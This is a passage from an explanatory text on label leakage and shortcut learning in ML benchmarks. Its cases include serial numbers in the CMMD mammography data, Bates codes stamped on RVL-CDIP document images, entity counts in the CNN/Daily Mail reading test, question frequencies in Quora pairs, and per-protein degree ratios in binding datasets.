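After the pooled data failed one of their checks, Toufah and colleagues used only D1, where the two diagnoses are almost equally common. D1 passed their tests of image dimensions and texture. They then trained a classifier with the serial number as its only input. On 331 test breasts from D1, its AUC was 0.9926. Age, which has a real association with cancer, gave an AUC of 0.6744.

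They also repeated the test with 20 random group-wise splits of D1, which keep all of a patient's records on the same side so that the classifier cannot simply recognise patients from training. The average AUC was 0.9871, and no split gave less than 0.9852. They label the result exploratory because they added the serial-number check after D1 had passed the other checks, but an AUC this high and stable is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

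Sorting the breasts by serial number shows why. The table gives the share that are malignant in each tenth of the sorted list, from the lowest numbers to the highest.

| Tenth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 54% | 36% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% | 98% |

The list contains long runs of one diagnosis, so a new patient usually has the same diagnosis as the training patients with nearby numbers. Ranking breasts only by the share of malignant cases in their tenth of the list would give an AUC of about 0.94. The classifier did better, so the tenths with both diagnoses must contain shorter runs.

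A simpler rule that treats higher numbers as riskier would have an AUC of only about 0.64, because the tenths with no malignant cases lie in the middle. A researcher who looked only for a steady trend would greatly underestimate the leak. The pattern is what one would expect if someone sorted batches of patients by diagnosis before numbering them, but Toufah and colleagues did not establish how it arose.

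They ran the same test on CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film mammograms whose patient identifiers look like P_00016. The average AUC was 0.5308 for images with calcifications (small calcium deposits), 0.4777 for images with masses, and 0.5399 for both together. Among the calcification images, 66% of the last tenth by patient number are malignant, compared with 34% to 46% in each of the other nine, but this difference is too small to help a model much. Numbering patients in sequence is therefore not a problem if the sequence has little to do with the diagnosis.

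CBIS-DDSM may still leak labels in other ways. Image dimensions alone predicted malignancy with an average AUC of 0.654 when the two kinds of image were pooled, though the researchers did not investigate why.

### What the CMMD result means for image models

As Toufah and colleagues point out, a model that receives only the pixels has no access to the serial number. The AUC of 0.9926 shows what a model could achieve if the number were among its inputs, not how far published results on CMMD are inflated.

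An image model could still benefit indirectly if the appearance of the images changed along with the numbers, as it did in the KDD Cup data. This was not tested within D1, but there is a weak hint of such a difference between the two sub-collections. Four simple texture measurements predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.6275 in the pooled data and 0.5810 in D1 alone, perhaps because images from D1 and D2 look slightly different. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could also be chance.

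The order of the records can distort an evaluation even if the model never receives the serial numbers. If a researcher trained a model on the first 80% of D1 and tested it on the rest, without shuffling, about 39% of the training breasts would be malignant, compared with 99% of the test breasts. A program that called every breast malignant would be 99% accurate. Toufah and colleagues withdrew part of another benchmark because it used D1.

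### Good analysis or exploitation

The KDD Cup winners openly described their use of the patient numbers. Perlich and colleagues accept that the leak is not a useful pattern for real applications, but consider its discovery "an integral and important part of successful data analysis". Rosset and colleagues describe what the team did as "intentional exploitation of leakage in the artificial competitive settings". They argue that the real danger is models that use a leak without their builders' knowledge.

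The INFORMS contest supports this argument. The task was to identify patients with pneumonia, so the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the hospital records. A record with no diagnosis codes left was therefore likely to belong to a pneumonia patient. The team estimated that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's full entry scored 0.83. The winning entry scored 0.88 with an input that represented the leak explicitly, but software that built inputs automatically reached 0.88 without that input, so a team could have won without noticing the leak.

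Perlich told Data Skeptic that many other KDD Cup entrants probably regarded using patient numbers as "a form of cheating". She countered that entrants may use anything in a contest's dataset, and said she would have designed a different model for Siemens to use in practice. She also argued that she could prove the data were flawed only because she had been bold enough to include the patient numbers.

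That last argument justifies testing the number more than it justifies submitting it. The team had already found the flaw through its comparisons on the training data, and could have told the organisers without using the number in its entry. Leaving the number out would not have removed the leak entirely, because the image features contained some of the same information. The team also published a detailed description of the leak, which let others discount the scores.

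*Leakage in data mining*, which Perlich co-wrote, helps explain why people disagree, because it bases what counts as legitimate information on an explicit statement of the modelling goal. Siemens wanted a model that could help radiologists, and the patient number was not legitimate for that goal. The entrants wanted the best score under the rules, which by Perlich's account allowed them to use anything in the dataset. The second task therefore rewarded the team that best understood how the organisers had assembled the data, and its result is weak evidence of whether a model can safely rule out cancer.

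The paper also mentions controversies around later contests, including the 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge, whose winners worked out which social network the anonymised data came from and matched it to public information. In the interview, Perlich called this "closer to cheating", partly because those who do it know exactly what they are doing. Her own team also knew what it was doing when it used the patient numbers, so a clearer difference is that the KDD Cup team used only the data the organisers had supplied, while the 2011 winners obtained answers from outside.

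## Identification codes printed on document images

In RVL-CDIP, a widely used benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type, the identifiers are part of the images, unlike the patient numbers in the mammography collections. Most pages have a code stamped on them, and any model that takes the page image as input can learn to use it.

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 greyscale images, usually of a document's first page, in 16 equally common categories such as letter, memo, invoice and resume. Researchers train models on 320,000 images and test them on 40,000. The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. According to *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (2023), the benchmark came without definitions of its categories, and it is unclear who assigned the original labels.

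During the litigation, the parties that handed over the documents stamped them with tracking codes, such as 2061002293 and TI1640-0529. Lawyers call these codes Bates numbers. They are arbitrary identifiers, because an invoice would still be an invoice with a different code.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of the whole benchmark, is the most detailed study of the codes' effect. Larson and Leach credit Saifullah and colleagues with noticing, in an earlier study, that the codes affected document classifiers.

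### How the codes differ between categories

Larson and Leach marked the codes by hand on 11,200 pages and found at least one on 92.0% of them. The share was 92.8% in Tobacco3482, a collection of 3,482 documents in ten categories from the same archive.

The position of the codes depends on the category. On handwritten pages, almost all of them are in a narrow strip at the right edge of the lower half of the page, while on emails they cluster in about three places.

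The characters in the codes also differ by category. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with 5, so a code that begins with anything else almost certainly isn't on a handwritten page. Larson and Leach conclude that a single character is nearly enough to identify this category, but only about three in ten codes that begin with 5 are on handwritten pages. A fifth of all codes begin with 5, including about half of those on resumes.

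If all letters count as one character and the categories are equally common, the best rule using only the first character would be right on about 20% of the pages with codes, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This is a rough estimate from the formula for the best score from identifiers alone.

Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, much as patients with neighbouring numbers often had the same diagnosis. Larson and Leach could not establish why, because there is no record of how the parties collected and numbered the documents. Perhaps offices filed documents of the same kind together, and someone then numbered each file from front to back.

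### Predicting the category from the code alone

To find out how much the codes reveal, Larson and Leach trained a classifier on information about the codes and nothing else from the page. They used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its 330 inputs covered the codes' position, size, format, first few characters and legibility. Other inputs gave the categories of the training pages with the nearest numbers. A training page's own label was never among its inputs, which avoids the error in Sharma's experiment with random category codes.

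The table shows how the accuracy on the 40,000 test pages rose as Larson and Leach added more inputs.

| Information about the codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 6.25% |
| Position, size and number of codes | 42.0% |
| Also length and kinds of characters | 44.9% |
| Also format and first one to five characters | 58.4% |
| Also categories of the nearest training codes | 66.5% |
| Also second code and legibility | 69.2% |

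The classifier reached 42.0% accuracy without reading any characters. A separate neural network, given only a small picture of each code, reached 59.0%, so an image model can use the codes without a transcription. Combining that network with the full classifier raised the accuracy slightly, to 69.9%.

For comparison, CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, correctly classified 43.7% of the test pages when given the whole page and the category names to choose from. This comparison somewhat favours the code classifier, because it was trained on 320,000 labelled examples and CLIP had no training on RVL-CDIP.

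The codes are much more informative for some categories than for others. This table gives the share of each category's pages that the classifier identified correctly and some features of the codes in the hand-marked sample. The last three columns cover only pages with a code.

| Category | Identified from codes | Pages without a code | Vertical codes | Five digits, then four | Codes with letters |
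|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 95.9% | 0% | 63% | 22% | 40% |
| Handwritten | 94.0% | 0% | 94% | 98% | 1% |
| Resume | 91.1% | 47% | 31% | 0% | 3% |
| Memo | 37.3% | 13% | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Letter | 36.4% | 12% | 84% | 43% | 6% |

For resumes, a missing code is itself a clue. Nearly half of them have none, while no other category is above 19%.

On Tobacco3482, the same kind of classifier was 56.5% accurate after training on only 2,611 documents, against a chance rate of 17.8%. *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification* (Larson, Duwal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reached roughly 40% on RVL-CDIP and 60% on Tobacco3482, according to its abstract in the proceedings of ACM's *DocEng '25*. The codes on RVL-CDIP did not become more informative between the two studies, so the 40% reflected the limits of the earlier classifiers. A low score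 from an identifier-only baseline may just mean that a better baseline is needed.

### The same information in the file names

RVL-CDIP's creators named the image files after the codes. A typical path ends in "qoc54c00/80035521.tif", where the folder is the document's identifier in the archive and the file name is its Bates number. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the file names alone, and it was 68.8% accurate. Adding the folder name raised the accuracy to 70.3%. The file names of Tobacco3482 gave 55.6%.

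This result confirms that the information comes from the numbering itself and not from how Larson and Leach located and transcribed the codes. It does not show a second leak in published scores, because models do not normally receive the file names.

Both classifiers probably also benefited from duplicates. About 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy among the training pages, and pages from one document can appear in both sets. If two such pages have neighbouring numbers, a classifier that looks up the nearest training code can find the label of a nearly identical page. Larson and Leach acknowledge that part of the accuracy comes from this overlap, but they do not measure how much.

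File names can also be legitimate evidence. Another paper in the same proceedings, *Document Classification using File Names*, proposes using them as a fast first step in sorting documents, for example in digital forensics. A name such as "invoice_march.pdf", chosen by someone who knew the file's contents, should still be informative in a new collection, unlike a Bates number from a tobacco lawsuit.

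### Erasing the codes

The classifiers show what a model could learn from the codes. Larson and Leach had to remove the codes from all 400,000 pages to find out what ordinary models had learned from them.

They trained YOLOv8, a system for locating objects in images, on 8,000 of the hand-marked pages. On other RVL-CDIP pages, 97.5% of the regions it marked were codes (its precision), and it found 96.8% of the codes (its recall). On Tobacco3482, its precision was 97.8% and its recall 93.7%, although it wasn't trained on any pages from that collection. This is a fairly easy test of whether the detector works on other collections, because the two come from the same archive and share some documents.

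The researchers then covered the codes with white pixels. For models that read text, they also deleted the codes from the output of the optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns images of text into characters.

They compared three conditions:

- The model trains and is tested on pages with codes, as in the published benchmark.
- The same model, without further training, faces test pages from which the codes have gone.
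- A new model of the same kind trains on pages without codes and faces test pages without codes.

The table shows the accuracy of some of the models. For the trained neural networks other than Donut and DocXClassifier, each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Model | Input | With codes | Erased from test pages only | Never had codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3% | 84.9% | 88.5% |
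| ResNet-50 | Image | 90.9% | 87.7% | 90.2% |
| DiT | Image | 92.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| BERT | Text | 92.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Image, text and layout | 94.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Word-count model | Text | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Donut | Image | 95.2% | 84.2% | Not retrained |
| DocXClassifier | Image | 94.0% | 93.2% | Not retrained |

Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the accuracy of the seven image models that Larson and Leach trained themselves by 3.1 to 4.8 points. When the training pages also lacked the codes, accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.0 points below the original. Across all 13 models that they trained both with and without the codes, this smaller drop ranged from about 0.1 to 1.0 points.

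Donut and DocXClassifier are public models that their developers had already trained on RVL-CDIP. Their scores differ by about a point on images with the codes, but removing the codes lowers Donut's score by 11.0 points and DocXClassifier's by 0.9.

Text models lost less than most image models, possibly in part because they often did not receive the code. The OCR software read it on only 42% of pages when it processed the whole page, because codes are often small, rotated or stamped over other text. The word-count model lost almost nothing. It treats each code as a separate word, and most codes are unique, so what it learns about one code rarely helps with another. BERT breaks long numbers into shorter pieces, so it can learn that certain opening digits go with certain categories.

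Erasing codes from test pages measures their average effect over many pages. To examine individual predictions, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a ResNet-50 they had trained on RVL-CDIP. LIME blacks out random combinations of regions in an image and estimates how much each region contributes to the model's answer.

LIME normally groups neighbouring pixels that look alike, which suits photographs but often cuts across the blocks of text on a document. Explanations based on these groups often hid the model's use of the codes. They revealed it when the regions followed the boxes that OCR software had drawn around text, presumably because a code then formed its own region. The OCR boxes also made repeated runs more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.43 and 0.79 for two standard ways of grouping pixels.

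### Models that never learned the codes

A fall in accuracy after erasure does not by itself show that a model was using the codes, because the white boxes might have covered useful content or made the pages harder to recognise in some other way.

Larson and Leach therefore ran the same test on zero-shot models, which chose among the 16 category names without training on RVL-CDIP. These models could not have learned which numbers go with which categories. If the white boxes had damaged the pages, these models' accuracy should have fallen too.

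Four zero-shot image models, including CLIP, scored 0.3 to 1.8 points higher without the codes. Jev, a commercial model designed to choose among given options, improved by an amount in the same range when it was run on the OCR text. The codes may have interfered slightly with these models' predictions.

The exception was Jev with page images as input, whose accuracy fell from 72.1% to 71.5%. The whole loss was in the file-folder category, where accuracy dropped from 79.9% to 69.4%. Accuracy on the other 15 categories changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

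Many pages in that category show the cover of a folder, with the code as one of the few printed marks. Erasing the code leaves the page almost blank. Jev then classified most of the affected pages as scientific publications or handwritten documents. The code had helped make the pages look like folders, but Jev had not been using a link between numbers and categories.

By contrast, the trained image models' accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points on file folders but fell by 3.3 to 5.2 points on the other categories. Damage to nearly blank pages therefore cannot explain their losses.

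The control does not rule out the possibility that erasing a code misled the trained models, which had learned from pages that nearly always had one. Resumes, for example, typically lack a code, so erasing the code from another document might push a model towards "resume". Zero-shot models would not make this mistake. The drop in performance after erasure may therefore come partly from losing a useful clue and partly from receiving a false one. Larson and Leach did not separate these effects, but either one means that the model had learned from the codes.

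### Sufficiency, reliance and score inflation

The figures of 69.2%, 11.0 points and 0.7 points all describe the effect of the same codes, but they measure different things.

Sufficiency is how well the identifiers predict the answer on their own. Reliance is how much a particular trained model depends on them. Score inflation is how much higher the model's benchmark score is than it would have been if the identifiers had never been available.

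Let A(*s*, *t*) be the accuracy of a model that trains on pages in state *s* and faces test pages in state *t*, where 1 means with codes and 0 means without. Then

reliance = A(1, 1) − A(1, 0)

score inflation = A(1, 1) − A(0, 0).

For ResNet-50, reliance is 90.9 − 87.7 = 3.2 points and score inflation is 90.9 − 90.2 = 0.7 points. The model regained the 2.5-point difference in accuracy by learning from other evidence on the page.

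Sufficiency can be high while score inflation is low because the codes and the rest of the page provide overlapping evidence. If a page has a letterhead, a greeting and a signature, a model can recognise it as a letter without the code. A model that classifies 90 of 100 pages correctly without codes can gain at most ten more with them. If the pages had been blank apart from the codes, a sufficiency of 69.2% would have meant a score inflation of about 63 points.

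The codes also seem to help least with categories that are already hard to tell apart. The 2023 paper on RVL-CDIP notes that the distinction between letters and memos is often unclear, and the code classifier identified these two categories worst.

A model can rely heavily on the codes even when they raise its score only slightly, because training does not favour the intended evidence when two clues point to the same answer, as with the stars and moons. A model that has come to depend on the codes does badly when they are missing, even if it could have learned to do nearly as well without them.

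Donut's loss of 11.0 points therefore measures its reliance on the codes, not how much they raised its score. That score inflation is unknown because nobody has retrained Donut without the codes. In the medical examples, the AUC from serial numbers in the Chinese mammography data measured sufficiency, whereas the KDD Cup team's gain from adding the patient group was closer to a measure of score inflation.

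The estimates of score inflation on RVL-CDIP are probably too low for the image models. A white box hides a code's characters but not its position or size, and the position, size and number of codes alone were enough for 42.0% accuracy. The "code-free" image models could therefore still have learned from the boxes. The detector also missed about 3% of the codes. DiT, LayoutLMv3 and a related model, LayoutLM, were initially trained on the full tobacco archive, which includes the RVL-CDIP test pages with their codes.

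The initial training of these models does not affect BERT or RoBERTa, a similar text model, and neither takes the white boxes as input. Both lost 0.9 points after retraining, which is cleaner evidence that the characters in the codes raise scores slightly, although the OCR text contained the code on fewer than half of the pages.

Even a small inflation of scores matters when researchers compare leading models, because the published scores of successive LayoutLM versions differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. One model could outrank another simply because it uses the codes more.

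Better OCR might also widen such gaps by giving a text model more codes to learn from. In Larson and Leach's tests, switching the OCR program from Tesseract to Textract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. They estimate that the codes account for at most about a third of this gain for BERT, RoBERTa and LayoutLM. For the word-count model, the difference between the programs was 9.1 points both with and without the codes, so better reading of the codes did not cause it.

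### How wrong labels make the codes more useful

Larson and Leach's team also checked the labels of all 400,000 pages, which took seven annotators about two years. The team judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong, though this figure depends on category definitions the team wrote. The 2023 paper had estimated 8.1% from a sample of test pages. The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, so the model that achieved it must have reproduced most of the wrong labels.

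Suppose a page fits none of the 16 categories, but its original label is "questionnaire" because of where it was in the archive. A model cannot work out this label from the content, but it may be able to guess it from the code printed on the page, since neighbouring codes may belong to other pages with the same label.

The results fit this explanation. In the test set, 3,553 pages had labels that the team could neither confirm nor replace with a single correct one. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy on these pages by 11.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other 36,446 pages.

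The image models lose more answers per page on the doubtful pages, but these pages make up only 9% of the test set, so by these figures they account for roughly a third of the lost answers. Larson and Leach's conclusion that most of the codes' effect falls on the doubtful pages is therefore true of the loss per page but not of the total. The remaining pages include 1,166 with a wrong label that the team could correct, so bad labels may account for a somewhat larger share.

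Stronger evidence comes from models trained on corrected labels, excluding pages whose labels the team could not settle. When the researchers erased the codes from the 36,446 test pages, the image models lost only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and LayoutLMv3 lost 0.1. Correcting the labels thus reduced reliance on the codes, even though the codes were still on the training pages. This is probably because correct labels match the page's content, so the model gains less from using the codes.

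### Documents from other sources

If the codes had kept models from learning the real task, models trained without them should do better on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach tested this on 1,002 pages they collected from a public document archive and the web. The pages belong to 12 of the 16 categories and have no tobacco-litigation codes.

Removing the codes from training did not consistently help. With the original labels, accuracy on the new pages fell by up to 3.4 points for some models and rose by up to 2.2 for others. ResNet-50 fell from 66.6% to 63.6%, while LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 85.6%. Correcting the labels raised accuracy far more, by 10.0 to 15.7 points for the image models.

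With only a thousand pages, some of these changes may be due to chance. The white boxes may also have made the test less fair. About 91% of the pages in the code-free version of RVL-CDIP have at least one box, and the new pages have none, so an image model that had learned to use the boxes would have lost that clue as well.

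## When the number of times an identifier appears gives the answer

In the medical and document benchmarks, the identifiers' values leaked the answer, so giving every record a new random number would have removed the leak from the numbers. How often an identifier occurs can also leak the answer, and renaming identifiers does not prevent this.

If someone renames the identifiers consistently, each new identifier occurs exactly as often as the one it replaced, whether the count covers one question or the whole dataset. A rule such as "choose the identifier that occurs most often" therefore picks the same object before and after the change. The five-object example had a leak of this kind, because the answer's identifier always occurred exactly once.

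### Counting names in news stories

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, built a reading test from about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles. Both sites summarise their articles in bullet points. The researchers turned these bullet points into questions by replacing one entity at a time, such as a person or place, with a blank that a model had to fill in after reading the article.

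A program could have answered some of these questions without reading the article. The researchers give the example "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", where "cancer" is the obvious guess. To prevent this, they replaced every entity with a marker such as "ent212", used the same marker for every mention of that entity in the article, and shuffled the markers each time a model loaded the question. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes the markers as pointers that presumably have no meaning of their own.

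Hermann and colleagues concluded that a model could now answer only by using the article, and that its score "truly measures reading comprehension capability". The first claim is right, but the second does not follow from it, because a model can use the article by only counting its markers. The researchers' own baselines show how well counting works.

| Method | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity in the article | 33.2% | 25.5% |
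| Most frequent entity that is not in the question | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Frame-semantic model | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Uniform Reader | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0% | 69.0% |

The average article has about 26 entities, so a random guess would be right roughly 4% of the time. The second rule does better than the first because a bullet point seldom mentions the same entity twice, so an entity already in the question is seldom the answer.

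The frame-semantic model analyses who did what to whom, but on CNN it beat the better counting rule by less than a point, and it used that rule when its analysis found no match. The Uniform Reader, a neural network that gives every word in the article equal weight, scored close to the counting rule. It may have learned little beyond counting, though similar scores do not prove this. The Attentive Reader, which learns which words to focus on, did far better.

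Counting works because summaries are mostly about the main people and places in a story, and articles mention those most often. Counting is a shortcut, like recognising cows by the grass around them, because the test was supposed to measure whether a model understands what the article says about each entity. It is not leakage, because the same pattern holds for news articles in general.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, measured how much counting added to a better model. Their classifier scored each entity on eight kinds of evidence, including its frequency, the position of its first mention, and whether the words around it matched the words around the blank. It was 67.1% accurate on CNN's development questions, a held-out set for comparing versions of a model. Removing frequency lowered accuracy to 63.7%. The only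 larger drop, to 60.5%, came from removing the matches between neighbouring words.

The better counting rule alone was right on 36.6% of the same questions, but frequency added only 3.4 points to a model with other evidence. The document codes had a similar gap between their accuracy alone and the points they added. The model's other inputs may also have partly made up for the loss of frequency, since an entity with many mentions has more chances to match the question.

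Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network, which set a record at the time with 72.7% on CNN and 76.0% on the Daily Mail. They then renumbered the markers in order of appearance, so that the first entity in each article became "entity1". Training became faster, and the scores rose to 73.6% and 76.6%. The new numbers acted as an index of how early each entity appeared, which may have helped, since removing the position of the first mention had lowered the classifier's score by 1.2 points. But the gain could also have come from having fewer rare markers to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

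The team also checked 100 CNN questions by hand. In 73 of them, some part of the article matched the question closely enough to indicate the answer, and the network got 69 of these right. Two questions required several sentences, and the network answered one correctly. The team considered the other 25 practically unanswerable, either because the software that grouped mentions of the same entity had made a mistake or because the question was too ambiguous. The network got four of those right. Most of its correct answers therefore came on questions it could match to a sentence, and its score was far above what counting could achieve.

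### How often a question appears on Quora

The counts can also leak the answer across a whole dataset. Quora, a question-and-answer website, published question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tried to predict the labels without reading the questions. They replaced each question with an identifier and kept only the list of which identifiers were paired.

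For each pair, they counted how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions are paired with both. Suppose the dataset consists of the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4 and 2–6. Question 1 occurs three times, question 2 occurs four times, and only question 3 is paired with both. None of these counts would change if someone renamed the questions.

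| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always the same answer) | 50.0% |
| Occurrences of the first question | 65.9% |
| Occurrences of the second question | 69.8% |
| Occurrences of both | 74.8% |
| Shared partners | 79.7% |
| All three numbers | 79.6% |
| 15 measures of how similar the texts are | 68.2% |
| Neural network that reads the text | 82.6% |

Predicting from the number of shared partners alone came within about three points of a neural network that read both questions. Zhang and colleagues report that such features were critical in a contest that used the data. Someone checking whether two new questions match would not have the dataset's list of pairs, so this is leakage and not just a shortcut.

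The likely cause is the way Quora balanced the data. The company said its first sample contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions". Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added questions occur only a few times each. If so, a pair of frequent questions would probably come from the original sample and be a duplicate, while a frequent question paired with a rare one would probably be an added non-duplicate. The labels follow this pattern, but the researchers did not know enough about Quora's procedure to confirm the explanation.

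They found the leak, in varying strength, in three of the five other collections they tested. In a ByteDance dataset for detecting fake news, the three numbers raised accuracy from 68.6% to 78.2%. More detailed measurements of the pairing structure raised it to 85.7%, compared with 86.5% for a network that read the text. In SNLI, where workers wrote sentences that follow from a description, contradict it or do neither, accuracy rose only from 33.7% to 36.6%. Some workers had reused the same sentence for many descriptions, and the most frequent sentences were more likely to follow from their descriptions. This may be because a vague sentence such as "People are outside" follows from many descriptions.

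A model that receives only the text can still learn the pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on the Quora questions, then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself. Every pair is a duplicate, but the network gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset. It may have memorized individual questions or learned wording typical of the added ones.

### Weighting the pairs to cancel the counts

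To correct the bias, Zhang and colleagues weighted the pairs. They first trained a classifier to estimate, from the three numbers alone, the probability *p* that a pair is a duplicate. If duplicates and non-duplicates are equally common overall, each duplicate gets weight 1/*p* and each non-duplicate gets 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose 90 of 100 pairs with the same counts are duplicates. Each duplicate has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each non-duplicate has a weight of 10. Each group has a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer favour either answer. The researchers used the weights in both training and testing.

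The table shows accuracy on the ordinary Quora test, the weighted test, questions paired with themselves, and two other sentence-pair datasets, MSRP and SICK.

| Model | Ordinary | Weighted | Same question twice | MSRP | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers only | 79.6% | 54.4% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Network trained without weights | 84.0% | 78.8% | 89.5% | 51.9% | 65.0% |
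| Network trained with weights | 82.9% | 80.1% | 92.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |

The correction removed most of the leak from the test. Under the weights, predicting from the three numbers scored only 2.8 points higher than always giving the more common answer, which scored 51.6%. Training with weights lowered the ordinary score by about a point but raised all the others, as one would expect if the network relied less on a pattern specific to Quora's data.

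The improvement on other collections is weak evidence that the network became useful elsewhere. Always giving the more common answer is right on 66.5% of MSRP's test pairs, well above either network's score on the full collection. The weights also ranged from about half the average to nearly 5,000 times the average, so small errors in *p* could greatly affect the results.

The method assumes that counts are unrelated to the answer outside the dataset. If people ask popular questions in more ways, some of the association is genuine, and the weights remove that part too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their assumptions fit the Quora data.

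### Proteins and drugs that mostly bind

Biologists often want to predict whether two things interact, such as two proteins, or a protein and a ligand (a molecule that may bind to it, such as a drug). A typical dataset labels each pair "binds" or "does not bind", and a protein can occur in many pairs. A model can predict the label for a new pair from how often the protein appears with each label in the training data.

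If a protein has *k*⁺ positive pairs and *k*⁻ negative pairs, its degree ratio is

ρ = *k*⁺/(*k*⁺ + *k*⁻).

Suppose half of the proteins bind in 90% of their recorded pairs and the other half in 10%, and all proteins occur equally often. A model that predicts "binds" for the first group and "does not bind" for the second is 90% accurate and has an AUC of 0.90. But it uses no information about the drug, so it gives every drug the same score for a given protein, and its AUC is 0.5 when a chemist uses it to predict which of 50 drugs will bind to one protein.

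Splitting the pairs at random preserves this shortcut, because most proteins in the test set then also occur in training. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, tested seven methods for predicting interactions between proteins, with separate scores for test pairs in which both proteins, only one, or neither had occurred in training. All seven performed significantly differently on the three groups.

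In ordinary random splits, both proteins also appeared in the training data for more than 99% of test pairs. But Park and Marcotte estimated that only 19.2% of the roughly 241 million possible pairs of human proteins consist of two proteins that already occur in reliable interaction data. Another 49.2% include one such protein, and 31.6% include none. An ordinary test score is therefore little evidence of how well a model would perform on the remaining four-fifths of possible pairs.

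Later methods had the same problem. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (2016) reports an AUC of 0.82 for its method in an ordinary test on Park and Marcotte's yeast data. The AUC was also 0.82 when both proteins were familiar, but 0.62 when one was new and 0.61 when both were. *SPRINT* (2017) compared five methods on Park and Marcotte's data and found that performance fell when one protein was new and fell again when both were.

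These drops do not show that the models were using counts, because a model might also have learned something real about the proteins it trained on, such as which kinds of partner each one binds. Park and Marcotte attribute the differences only partly to some proteins being more common among the positive or negative examples.

### Separating counts from chemistry

In *AI-Bind*, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2021) compared a model that used only the counts with DeepPurpose, a set of neural networks that take a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical structure as input. On data from BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements, the counts-only model had an AUC of 0.86, and the best DeepPurpose network had 0.85.

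The researchers then shuffled the sequences and structures in the training data but kept the numbers of positive and negative pairs the same for each protein and ligand. DeepPurpose did about as well as before. The network had apparently been using a protein's sequence as a long identifier to look up how often the protein binds.

The counts were informative partly because proteins and ligands with more measurements tended to bind more strongly. The rank correlation between the number of measurements and the average dissociation constant, which is lower for stronger binding, was −0.47 for proteins and −0.29 for ligands. Perhaps researchers run more tests on a protein after finding something that binds to it. Most proteins and ligands also had only positive or only negative records, so their degree ratios were 1 or 0.

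Performance also varies significantly with how researchers sample the negative pairs, according to an earlier finding cited by Li et al. (2025). Their paper examines whether researchers have overestimated how well machine learning predicts protein interactions.

Chatterjee and colleagues tried to give each protein and ligand both binding and non-binding examples. They linked proteins and ligands known to bind in a network, and added pairs at least seven links apart as non-binding examples. Their model, AI-Bind, also started from general descriptions of molecules that other neural networks had learned from 19.9 million compounds and about 547,000 proteins, without binding labels. The table gives the AUC on pairs in which both the protein and the ligand were new.

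| Model | Original data | Data with added negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MolTrans | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DeepPurpose | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| AI-Bind | Not tested | 0.75 |

The counts-only model must score 0.50 here because it has no record for a new protein or ligand. MolTrans, another neural network, had an AUC of 0.95 when both were familiar, so that score was almost no help in predicting its performance on new ones. AI-Bind's lead over DeepPurpose on the same data suggests that the general descriptions helped more than the added negatives. But many of those negatives are guesses, because two molecules can be far apart in the network just because nobody has tested them together.

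Testing on new entities stops a model from recognising a known group and predicting its average, which is how Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of shortcut in *Refnd*. But Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, point out that some models need known links to make predictions at all, and that when a prediction involves three entities, requiring all three to be new leaves too few usable records.

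Ahmadian and colleagues instead allowed entities from the training data in the test set but chose test pairs so that each entity had about as many positives as negatives. A protein that bound in 90% of its training pairs would bind in only about half of its test pairs, so its training record would not help a model predict the test labels. Balancing only the test set as a whole does not achieve this, because one protein can still have all positives and another all negatives.

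To measure the balance, they used the entropy of each entity's labels. If *r* is the share of positives, the entropy is

*H* = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*).

It is 1 when half the labels are positive, about 0.47 when nine in ten are, and 0 when all are the same.

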